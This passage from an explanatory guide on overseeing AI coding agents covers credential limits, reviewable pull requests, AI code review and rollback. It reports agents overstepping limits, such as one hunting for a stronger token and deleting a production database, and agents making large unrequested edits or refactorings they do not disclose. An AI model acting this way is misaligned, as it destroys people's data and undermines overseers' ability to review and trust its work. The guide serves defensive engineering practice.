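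Railway's account agrees on the main events. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on the company's website, but a deletion made through the API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee had already explained this difference to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, and called the deletion permanent.

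Crane complains that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers narrower tokens, including one for a single project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging could have prevented the deletion. But Crane wanted a token that could only change domains. Apart from an option for outside apps that lets users grant specific permissions, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which systems the holder can reach rather than what the holder can do there.

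Reports also conflict on whether PocketOS recovered its data. Crane wrote in his post that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. These statements were out of date within a day or two. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, later said Railway had restored the data about 30 minutes after the two men got in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

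The old backup and the full recovery are therefore two stages of the same case. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, which customers couldn't see. The data survived, but the car-rental businesses still spent a Saturday with renters at the counter and no record of their bookings. As in the Replit case, the recovery doesn't make the deletion reversible, because the customer couldn't count on it. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now also covers deletion requests from programs.

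### Credentials, identity and deletion protection

In both cases the agent could reach production while working on something else. The most reliable fix is to give it credentials that don't work in production. An agent working on staging needs only a staging token, and a team can go further by keeping production in a separate cloud account. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev argues that this works better than blocking particular commands.

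Separation fails if the agent can find a more powerful token. PocketOS's agent went looking for other credentials instead of using the ones for its task. Production tokens therefore shouldn't be anywhere the agent can read them. Railway now offers a connection for agents that leaves no token on the disk and restricts them to predefined tools. An agent may still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, and the connection does nothing about old tokens left in files, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" through it is too strong.

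The agent also needs to verify which environment it is in. A folder called `staging` proves little, and neither does the purpose of the task. Before a clean-up like Grigorev's, an agent could run:

```
aws sts get-caller-identity
terraform state list
terraform plan -destroy -out=cleanup.tfplan
```

The first command returns the number of the AWS account in use, which the agent can compare with the team's recorded number for the test account. The second lists the resources in the state file, and the third saves a plan of everything a destroy command would delete. The account number would not have helped Grigorev, because both projects shared one AWS account, but either of the other commands would have listed the production database. At PocketOS, the agent could have asked Railway which service and environment used the volume. According to Crane, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the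 deletion would affect only staging, and neither Crane's description nor the agent's suggests that it checked.

Deletion protection is useful when both of these precautions fail. AWS won't delete a database while protection is on, and `prevent_destroy` makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the database. Grigorev now uses both protections. `prevent_destroy` is part of the configuration, so it no longer applies if an agent removes the database's entry from the file, which also makes Terraform plan the deletion. AWS's protection stays on in that case, but an agent can turn it off if its credentials allow that.

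A delay before deletion, such as Railway's 48 hours, lets a team undo a mistake that nobody caught beforehand, provided someone notices before the delay ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a team that lost a rarely used database on a Friday evening might not find out until Monday, after the 48 hours had passed.

Permissions were also at issue in a disputed outage at AWS in December 2025. GeekWire summarises a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The sources described a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the problem affected one cost-reporting service in one region and could have happened with any tool. In its statement, Amazon neither confirms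 nor denies that the agent deleted anything. Even by Amazon's account, someone or something had too much access, and the company responded by requiring a second person's review for production access.

### Urgent repairs

One objection to tiers is that they delay repairs when a live system is failing. If customers can't place orders at 3 a.m., an agent that has found the cause shouldn't have to wait for someone to wake up and read a plan.

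The rule for deciding when to ask, p × d × L > c, partly answers this, because an outage raises the cost of waiting (c). Suppose a shop loses $200 a minute during an outage and an engineer takes ten minutes to respond, so asking costs $2,000. The agent has a 5% chance of being wrong (p), and the engineer would notice half of its mistakes (d). If mistakenly restarting a server would cost $500 (L), asking would prevent an expected loss of $12.50, so the agent should restart it at once. The agent should wait before replacing the database, because a mistake there would cost $1 million and asking would prevent an expected loss of $25,000.

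A team can therefore pre-approve emergency steps such as restarting a server, returning to the previous release, or adding capacity up to a limit. For anything else in tier 3, the agent can page an engineer and have the plan ready when she arrives. Most of the time in such a repair is spent finding the cause, which the agent can do with read-only credentials.

Engineers sometimes make repairs outside Terraform, such as enlarging a server by hand. The next plan will then include shrinking the server, because the configuration still gives the old size. HashiCorp provides a refresh-only mode that updates the state file to match the real server, but someone must also correct the configuration, or applying a later plan may undo the repair. An agent running a routine change should treat an unexpected line in the plan as a possible reversal of an emergency fix and ask about it.

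Neither of the two deletions above happened during an emergency. Grigorev was removing duplicates and PocketOS's agent was working on staging, so taking a few minutes to read a plan would have caused almost no disruption. The objection is stronger for people who work alone, since they never have a colleague to review a plan. Grigorev decided that separate cloud accounts and a formal approval system were too much for one person. He moved the new website into its own Terraform project, made backups independent of Terraform and kept a single AWS account, accepting the remaining risk. He also wrote in his first write-up that he now runs Terraform commands himself, which takes a solo developer little extra effort.

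### Small edits with wide effects

The size of an infrastructure edit is a poor guide to its risk, so reviewing only an agent's large changes can miss dangerous ones. If an agent renames a database by changing one word in the configuration, Terraform finds one entry missing and another that is new, and plans to delete the old database and create an empty one. A special entry can mark the change as a rename, but the agent has to add it itself.

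Terraform can also replace one resource whenever another changes, if a team has configured this with `replace_triggered_by`. An agent may then edit a harmless-looking value in one file and cause Terraform to replace a resource defined in a different file. The replacement appears in the plan but not in a diff of the edit, so the risk tiers should apply to the plan.

A plan lists what will happen to each object but not what depends on it. A one-line change to a network rule may cut off a payment service that isn't in the plan because Terraform doesn't manage it. Changing `deletion_protection` from `true` to `false` appears as an update in place, with the same symbol as adding a label, although it removes the last obstacle to deleting a database. The team should therefore put certain settings in tier 3 by name, whatever symbol the plan gives them. These include access rules, deletion protection,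 domain settings and any file that several systems share.

People also make mistakes of this kind without agents. In March 2026, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents at its online shop had involved AI tools. It said the cause of that incident was an engineering team's error, which its systems had allowed to have a "broader impact than it should have". A company can limit the impact of an error by applying a change to one region or a few servers first and watching the results before continuing. This works well for new settings and new releases, but not for deleting a single shared database, because the deletion affects everything that uses it at once.

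## Keeping changes small enough for a person to review

A change is reviewable if a competent person can tell, in the time they have, what it does, why the author made it, how the author tested it and what could go wrong. Terraform lists what a change will do before anyone applies it, but with ordinary code a reviewer has to work out the effects from the diff, the line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes.

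The time limit matters because agents produce work faster than people can read it. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests waiting in the morning. A colleague could understand almost any pull request given a free week, but few have that much time to review one.

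Recording a change doesn't make it reviewable. Git stores every line of a 5,000-line commit labelled "updates". That record helps an investigator after an accident, but it doesn't help a colleague decide whether to accept the commit.

Passing the tests does not make a change reviewable either, since tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that pairs real bug reports with tests for the repair. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a stronger set of tests rejected 2,682 of 14,446 agent-written repairs that had passed the original tests, or 18.6%. Some of the stronger tests check for behavior beyond what the bug report described, so the true share of wrong repairs is probably lower. Tests are also poor at detecting excess permission, because a program with too much access usually passes every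 test that a properly restricted one would.

Reviewers tend to pay less attention to the later files in a large change. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an online experiment with 106 participants and two planted defects. The harder defect was found by 34 participants when its file came first in the list and by 18 when it came last. Position made no significant difference for the easier defect. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that each additional file in a pull request is associated with an 8.7% drop in the odds that a given file receives any comment. If that rate holds, ten extra files would correspond to a drop of about 60% in the odds.

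### Habits that make a diff easier to judge

Each change should have one purpose, because different purposes call for different checks. A bug fix should change the program's behaviour, while a refactor, which reorganises code, should not. When one diff contains both, the reviewer has to decide line by line which check applies. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, cite a controlled study by Tao and Kim in which people answered questions about a mixed change more accurately when they saw it split into separate groups.

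The program should still run after every commit in a series. `git bisect` finds the commit that introduced a bug by repeatedly testing the version halfway through the remaining history, so searching a thousand commits takes only about ten tests. The search stalls if it lands on a version that doesn't start. The Linux kernel's guidelines therefore require the kernel to build and run after each patch.

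Requiring every commit to run limits how finely an agent can split its work. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one edit replaces the only available storage option, `local`, with `sqlite`, and another changes the default from `local` to `sqlite`. If either edit is committed alone, the program fails to load, so the two belong in one commit. The researchers ran four existing splitting methods on 131 agent-written patches, and between 20.6% and 37.4% of the resulting histories contained at least one version that wouldn't run.

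The agent should work on a separate branch, so that a reviewer can reject the change without undoing anything. Once review has started, the agent should add new commits rather than rewrite old ones. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were less likely to succeed if somebody force-pushed during review. Some projects require force-pushes, so the link may not be causal, but a reviewer who returns to a rewritten branch can't easily see what has changed since they last read it.

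Formatting changes and generated files need separate commits. An automatic formatter can change 2,000 lines without affecting how the program behaves, and a reviewer can check the changes by running the same formatter and comparing the results. That check fails if the agent has also edited one of the lines itself.

An agent should leave all unrelated edits out of a change. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to remove three lines of unused code and changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. In another project, an agent that was asked to lengthen a timeout in a test added so much else that a developer told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum".

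These cases are extreme, and people also mix unrelated changes. Tian and colleagues found refactoring that nobody had requested in about 21% of 3,691 agent-written patches for bugs and feature requests in Java projects, compared with 37% of the patches people wrote for the same issues. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently. Agents don't always disclose their refactoring, though, and *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) reports that 36.6% of agents' refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring.

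An agent should save every script to a file before running it, whether the agent wrote or downloaded it, so that a reviewer can see exactly what ran and rerun it.

Commit messages should state what the agent assumed and what it didn't test, since neither appears in the diff. A wrong message can be worse than none. Jiang and colleagues gave repair agents a patch that had broken something, split into a history of smaller commits. In one attempt, the agent kept doubting a correct repair because it contradicted a misleading commit message. Overall, the histories helped, and the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.9% to 31.3% with one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% with another. The agents also received the result of a `git bisect` search, so splitting alone doesn't account for the gain.

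When an agent reports that all tests pass, it should include the command it ran, the commit it tested and the output. The reviewer can then rerun the tests, which gives better evidence than the agent's report.

### Dividing a 1,200-line change

Suppose the agent with the failing test corrects the leap-year calculation and keeps going. It upgrades the project's date library and moves date functions from 24 files into one. It also finds that the database still holds wrong delivery dates for existing orders, so it writes a script to correct them and gives the delivery service the access the script needs. It then opens a single 1,200-line pull request, titled "Fix delivery dates in leap years", which passes all the tests.

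A reviewer could easily miss this line:

```
GRANT ALL ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO delivery_service;
```

Until now the delivery service could only read orders. The new line lets it change or delete every record in the main part of the database, including customers' accounts. Nothing in the title suggests that the pull request affects permissions.

The refactor can also hide mistakes. When a function moves, the diff shows its lines as deleted from one file and added to another. If the agent changed `<` to `<=` during the move, the altered line looks like all the other new lines. The upgraded library might also interpret dates without a time zone differently and shift some deliveries by a day. If the team discovers any of this after release and reverts the pull request, the leap-year bug comes back too.

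The same work is much easier to judge as a series.

| Order | Change | Lines | What the reviewer has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leap-year fix and its tests | 58 | Are the dates right around 29 February? |
| 2 | Database permission and the correction script | 30 | Should this service be able to alter orders, and how much of them? |
| 3 | Date library upgrade | 612, of which a tool generated 611 | Does anything in the new version's release notes affect this project? |
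| 4 | Refactor | 500 | Does everything behave as it did before? |

The fix comes first because customers are seeing wrong dates, and its tests help check the later steps. The correction script has to wait for the fix, or it would save the same wrong dates again. The upgrade comes before the refactor because the reorganised code uses functions that only the new version has. In the upgrade, the line that names the new version and the generated list of exact package versions have to be in the same change, because npm's clean-install command fails if the two disagree. For the refactor, the reviewer can run `git diff --color-moved`, which marks moved lines so that edited ones stand out.

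The developer asked only for the fix. The agent should therefore open the first pull request and ask whether she wants the rest.

The permission change is the riskiest part, although it is the shortest. It alters what a live service can do, which puts it in tier 3, so the developer reviews it with a colleague and applies it herself. A good description, again with invented details, might read:

> This change lets the delivery service correct saved delivery dates. The service can currently only read orders, and `GRANT UPDATE (delivery_date) ON orders TO delivery_service` lets it overwrite one column. It still can't add or delete orders or change anything else in them. Orders placed before the leap-year fix have dates that are a day out, and `scripts/correct-dates.js` recalculates them for orders that haven't shipped. On a copy of the staging database at commit `4f2a91c`, the script changed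 312 of 2,140 dates, and I compared 20 of them with a calendar. Running it with `--dry-run` on the same copy should list the same 312. I haven't tested it while customers are placing orders. I assumed that no other program writes to this column, but I searched only this repository. If the script is wrong, customers will see wrong delivery dates. It saves the old dates to a file first. Removing the permission afterwards won't restore the old dates, but I'd still like it removed, because the script needs to run only once.

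Writing the description also improved the change, because the agent would have had to notice that the service didn't need access to every table when it tried to explain why it did.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

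| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase. Approvals without a comment roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers absorbed the extra work mainly by looking less closely.

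Crude measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Pull request authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results don't show that lighter review was harmless. The merge rate could have stayed steady because reviewers became more lenient, and a problem leads to a reversal only if someone notices it and chooses to undo the change. The study doesn't directly measure defects, outages or how hard the code is to maintain.

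The doubling also reflects more than AI's effect, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, and the early adopters were already more productive. When He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Other firms would probably gain less, because this company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest.

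### How agents' pull requests fare elsewhere

Public projects are wary of large changes from agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that popular repositories accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, and that larger changes did worse for every agent. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), unmerged pull requests were larger, touched more files and failed more automatic checks. Each additional failed check lowered the odds of acceptance by about 15%. Hard tasks tend to need large changes, so difficulty may partly explain why larger changes do worse.

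Evidence on review effort is conflicting. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that public projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, even though pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. That study controlled for the author, the month and the size of the change, whereas the public projects may have merged agents' work faster because they gave agents easier tasks.

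A quick merge may also mean that nobody reviewed the change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that a person had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations that do AI work, human reviewers had begun writing fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI.

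### The cost of many small changes

Splitting a change creates work because someone has to open each pull request, recall the background and wait for the checks to finish. Each request also interrupts a reviewer. Splitting can also hide a bad design. For example, if three pull requests separately add a table, a setting and a permission, each may look reasonable, and reviewers may not notice that together they create a second customer database.

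To address the design problem, the agent can write a one-page plan before the series begins, listing the pieces and explaining how they fit together. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than single actions. The agent can also keep pieces that serve one goal in a single pull request as separate commits, so a reviewer can read them one at a time or together.

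The extra work of splitting changes is a stronger objection. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), a controlled experiment, examined how splitting a change affects the defects reviewers find, the time they take and how well they understand the change. The benefit it reported was fewer unfounded complaints from reviewers, which saves the code's author some trouble but matters less than catching more bugs.

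Agents should therefore split changes by purpose rather than make each one as short as possible. Renaming a function in 300 files serves one purpose, and a reviewer can check it by repeating the rename, so splitting it into 30 pull requests would only waste time. The 1,200-line change should be split because its parts need different reviewers and tests, and the team may want to reverse one part without the others. If agents open more pull requests than people can read even when changes are split well, the team needs to limit how many an agent may have open at once.

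### Whether AI reviewers make readable code unnecessary

*The End of Code Review* (2026) raises a more radical objection, arguing that people needn't read code at all if coding agents can review it instead. Part of its evidence is that the best systems went from solving about 1.7% of SWE-bench tasks to more than 70% by late 2025. But those tasks measure whether an agent can write a patch that passes the project's tests, not whether it can do a reviewer's job of noticing what the tests miss.

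The most extensive evidence on how well agents find bugs in pull requests comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. They then had agents review those pull requests without telling them that they contained a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs among its five most serious findings, at about $3 per review. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

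Those figures come from 1,000 tasks in public projects. On 800 tasks from two large private codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the rest of the project. The benchmark also measures only whether a reviewer finds a known bug, not how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

Shen and colleagues measured both kinds of error on a smaller scale. They had three Claude 5.5 models each review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a tool for building websites, at three levels of effort. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong. Across the nine combinations of model and effort, the models accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). Even the best combination, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

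Two of the three authors work for a company whose product relies on AI review, so they had little reason to make it look bad. But their labels are open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require the behaviour that the patch lacked. In a third benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest agent found only about a third of known defects. The gap between a third and 72% shows how much the results depend on which bugs and agents researchers choose.

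Adding a second AI reviewer helps less if it misses the same bugs as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of bugs. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of bugs escape both, but if they miss the same bugs, 30% do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the second case is closer to the truth when the code's author and its reviewer are models from the same family. It adds that a reviewer with no separate statement of what the code is for can only check the code against itself.

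There is little direct evidence on shared blind spots. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records rarely show which model wrote or reviewed a change. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) ran a controlled test with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also couldn't verify some of the session records.

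Yang and colleagues describe a clearer case from Selenium, a browser-testing tool. A code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was meant to do, but the condition did something else. Every model approved the change. An agent that misunderstands its own change can describe it wrongly and mislead reviewing models in the same way, whichever company made them.

AI reviewers also do better with changes that are easy for people to read. In CRBugBench, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of diff size lowered the odds of finding the bug by about 41%, and mixing different kinds of change lowered them further. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend splitting unrelated changes into smaller pull requests, even when an agent will review them.

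Human reviewers and agents also notice different things. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the agents were better at finding severe bugs. Together, people and the best agent found 82.1% of the bugs in the benchmark, which shows that the agent missed some bugs that people had caught. The figure doesn't measure how good human reviewers are, because the way the researchers chose the bugs guaranteed that people had found half of them.

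Yang and colleagues conclude that AI review alone is adequate only for narrow changes with minor consequences. In the delivery-date series, an AI reviewer is well suited to searching the 500-line refactor for a stray `<=`, provided it has the original request and not just the agent's description. A person should decide whether the delivery service should be able to alter orders, and she can read the 30-line version in a few minutes.

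## Preparing rollback before making a change

Reviewers miss some mistakes, and an agent working overnight can make one before anyone looks. A rollback limits the damage, but only if the agent has prepared it beforehand. It also has to be the right kind of rollback, because "undo" can mean any of four operations that restore different things.

### Four operations people call undo

Suppose the agent's leap-year fix contains a mistake. The team releases it, and for a day the website replaces correct delivery dates with wrong ones and emails the wrong dates to customers.

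If the agent had noticed the mistake before committing, it could have restored a checkpoint (a saved state of the files). After the commit, a colleague can run `git revert`, which adds a new commit that reverses the old one. The website keeps saving wrong dates until the team releases the reverted code, and the wrong dates already saved stay in the database. A backup from before the release has the right dates but lacks the orders placed since. Nobody can withdraw the emails, so the company has to compensate for them, perhaps by sending a correction and refunding anyone who stayed home to wait for a parcel.

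| Operation | What it restores | What it leaves changed |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | Saved files, and often the conversation with the agent | Databases, sent messages, and any file the checkpoint didn't cover |
| Reverting a commit | The code as it was before that commit | The live system until the next release, the data the faulty code wrote, and the old text in Git's history |
| Restoring a backup | Data as it stood when the backup ran | Code and outside systems, while records added since the backup disappear |
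| Compensating | Part of the earlier situation, such as a customer's money | The original event and whatever people did because of it |

The wrong rollback operation can leave the harm in place. If an agent commits an access token and then reverts the commit, the token disappears from the current files, but anyone with access to the repository can still read it in the history. The developer has to revoke the token as well.

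### Seven steps around a risky change

The script that corrects saved delivery dates is a good example because it changes live orders. The developer runs it herself, but the agent can prepare nearly everything. The figures are invented.

1. Record the current state. The agent notes which commit and release are in use and counts the orders the script should change, here 4,870 out of 31,200. Without those numbers, nobody could tell later whether a restoration was complete.
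2. Protect uncommitted work. The agent lists it with `git status` and saves it as a commit on a separate branch. `git stash`, which sets changes aside, is quicker, but by default it leaves out files that Git isn't tracking yet.
3. Confirm that a recovery copy exists where the operation can't reach it. The script saves the old dates to a file, but a careless clean-up of the project folder could delete that file. The agent therefore copies it to storage where its token can add files but not change or delete them. It then opens the copy and counts 4,870 dates.
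4. Write the recovery steps as exact commands, with the time they take and the name of somebody who can run them. They mustn't depend on anything the change could break, such as a log-in page that uses the same database.
5. Set the condition for using them. For example, the developer will restore the old dates if any delivery moves by more than one day or if more than 4,870 orders change.
6. Make the change, starting with a small batch. The developer corrects 50 orders and inspects them before running the rest.
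7. Verify the result in the database itself, because the script's closing message only repeats what the script was meant to do. The recovery file stays until the affected orders have shipped.

The condition in step 5 has to describe the harm rather than rely on a program's own report of success. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before commands it considers uncertain, such as `pip install`. If the command returns a non-zero exit code, which normally signals an error, the system restores the snapshot. Otherwise it discards the snapshot. A command that deletes the wrong folder without an error returns zero, so the system would discard the only copy of that folder.

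### What checkpoints cover in four products

Companies advertise checkpoints in their coding tools as a way to recover from mistakes, and checkpoints do work for ordinary edits. The table is based on the companies' documentation for their tools' main local sessions.

| | Claude Code | Cursor | Gemini CLI | VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in supported sessions |
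| When it saves | At each prompt from the user | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Before an approved file edit | Before each request |
| What a restore returns | Files Claude changed with its editing tools | The agent's changes to the code | All project files, with `/restore` | Affected files in the workspace |
| Effects of shell commands | Not tracked | Not specified | No checkpoint before a command | Not reversed |
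| Effects on remote systems | Not covered | Not specified | Not covered | Not reversed |

Anthropic explains that rewinding undoes edits Claude makes with its editing tool but not changes made by shell commands. This is the most important limit on rewinding. Suppose Claude renames a function with its editing tool and then runs the shell command `sed -i` to update the 40 files that call it. Rewinding restores the function's old name but leaves the new name in the 40 files, so the program no longer runs. A commit made before the session would let the developer restore the function and the 40 files.

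Claude Code's rewind also skips linked files and usually misses edits by subagents, which are helpers the main agent starts for part of a job. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the last 100 checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history.

Gemini CLI has two rollback features that are easy to confuse. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, `/restore` brings back the conversation and a snapshot of the whole project stored in a hidden Git repository. It can therefore undo changes that later shell commands made to the project's files, but a session that runs only shell commands may never create a snapshot. `/rewind` undoes only edits made by the agent's editing tools, according to Google's *Rewind*. If the user rewinds the code but not the conversation, the model may continue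 as if its edits were still there, so Google advises telling the model that they were undone.

Cursor's 2025 documentation says that it stores checkpoints on the user's computer, apart from Git, and clears them automatically. An employee says in the forum thread *Cursor 3* that checkpoints still work as they did before. Another employee confirms in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* that cloud sessions have no restore button. In March 2026, one user reported that restoring a checkpoint had left subagents' edits in place.

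Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns VS Code users that restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to external services. To undo those, users need Git or the affected service's recovery controls.

Checkpoints can also miss changes because of size limits. The command-line version of Copilot doesn't save files over 10 MB, and if one turn changes more than 500 files, it saves none of that turn's changes, so a mass deletion could go unsaved. GitHub's guide also contradicts itself about what a rewind does to the user's own work. One passage says it leaves alone any files the user has since edited, but a warning on the same page says it reverts manual edits and deletes new files. The warning matches GitHub's description of the feature in May 2026 and may be out of date. Until GitHub clarifies this, users should commit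 their own edits before rewinding.

Salesforce's *Checkpoints* describes an agent that saves a snapshot of the workspace after every tool use, including commands. But Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that its Hermes Agent now leaves snapshots off by default because their storage adds up and most users never roll back.

### Renaming a database column in stages

None of these checkpoints would help with a live database, where ease of rollback depends largely on the order of the steps. Suppose the team wants to rename the `delivery_date` column in the `orders` table to `due_date`. One command can do this, but programs still using the old name will fail at once. If the new release turns out to be faulty, the team has to rename the column back and replace the release at the same moment.

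A slower method keeps both columns for a while.

| Step | Change | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty `due_date` column | Remove it |
| 2 | Release code that writes every date to both columns | Return to the earlier release |
| 3 | Copy the older dates into `due_date` | Clear `due_date` and copy again |
| 4 | Switch readers to `due_date` | Switch them back |
| 5 | Stop writing to `delivery_date` | Write to both again, copy the newer dates back, then switch readers |
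| 6 | Some weeks later, remove `delivery_date` | Recreate it from `due_date` or a backup |

Writing to both columns has to begin before the copying. Otherwise, an order that arrives after the copy but before the new code would have no `due_date`. In PostgreSQL, a common database program, the agent can fill the gaps and then count the rows where the two columns disagree:

```
UPDATE orders SET due_date = delivery_date
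WHERE due_date IS NULL;

SELECT count(*) FROM orders
WHERE due_date IS DISTINCT FROM delivery_date;
```

The count should be zero before anyone switches the readers. If it isn't, some program is still writing only to the old column.

Up to step 4, the team can return to the earlier release without losing any dates, because the old column is still complete. Rollback stops being simple at step 5. Suppose the team stops writing to `delivery_date` at nine on Monday morning and finds a serious fault a day later. By then customers have placed 600 orders and changed the dates of 40 older ones. If the team just reinstalls the old release, it will find 600 blank dates and 40 that look right but are outdated. The blanks are easy to spot, but vans could go out on the wrong day before anyone noticed the outdated ones.

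Restoring Monday morning's backup over the live database would be worse, since it would erase all 600 orders. It is better to resume writing to both columns, copy `due_date` into `delivery_date` for every row, run the count again, and only then switch the readers back.

After step 6, the old values exist only in backups. This does no harm if the change was only a rename and the values were copied correctly. But suppose `delivery_date` also held the hour of delivery, and somebody created `due_date` to hold only the day. The team would have to restore a backup into a separate database and copy the missing hours across by order number. If a customer had changed the delivery since the backup, a person would have to decide which value was right. The hour would never have been saved for orders placed after step 5.

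The team should let step 5 run long enough to include infrequent jobs, such as a month-end report that might still read the old column. Each step needs its own pull request. If an agent puts all six steps in one migration because they belong to the same task, the team has no easy way to roll back.

### Backups that nobody has tried to restore

In July 2026, a developer lost the live database of a personal website after connecting Claude Opus 5 directly to it and letting the agent run commands and fix problems on its own. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command whose name suggests that it only compares things. Prisma manages a database's structure through migrations, which are saved scripts that each make a small change to the structure. To replay them, Prisma uses a scratch database, called a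 shadow database, which it empties first. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer recovered part of the content from backups and data that survived elsewhere, but had to rebuild the site and refill it. Two tables were lost entirely because they were missing from the outdated migrations folder. A team might well rely on such a folder to recreate its database. Building an empty test database from it beforehand would have exposed the two missing tables in minutes. This account comes from one person's post, but the mechanism is plausible and could occur without the agent ignoring any instruction.

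A backup may be empty, weeks old or locked with a password that nobody kept, and only a restore will reveal such problems. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, notes that PocketOS's backups sat on the same volume as its live data. Grigorev, who lost his backups along with his database, admits in Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder's production database, Indian-origin peer slams 'childish' prompt* that he "had not fully tested the restore path end-to-end". He has since planned regular restore tests.

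To test a backup, the team restores the latest one into an empty database, starts the application on it, compares row counts with the live system and times the whole process. The timing matters because a restore that takes nine hours may be useless to a shop that can close for only one hour.

The rule for deciding when to ask, p × d × L > c, can be used to estimate the value of testing a saved copy. In the earlier example of deleting a shared branch, p was 0.05, d was 0.5 and L was 2,400 minutes. If a saved copy reduces L to five minutes, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.125 minutes, which doesn't justify a one-minute interruption. But if there is a 5% chance that the copy is unusable, the average loss rises to about 125 minutes and asking prevents about 3.1, so the agent should still ask. It could skip asking only if the chance of failure were below about 1.5%, and it can't claim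 that without having opened the copy.

A synchronised online copy isn't a sufficient backup on its own, because deleting the local file normally deletes the online copy within seconds. Claude deleted law professor William Baude's lecture notes, but he got them back because Dropbox keeps earlier versions, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*. Most such services keep old versions only for a limited time, so a deletion that nobody notices within that time becomes permanent.

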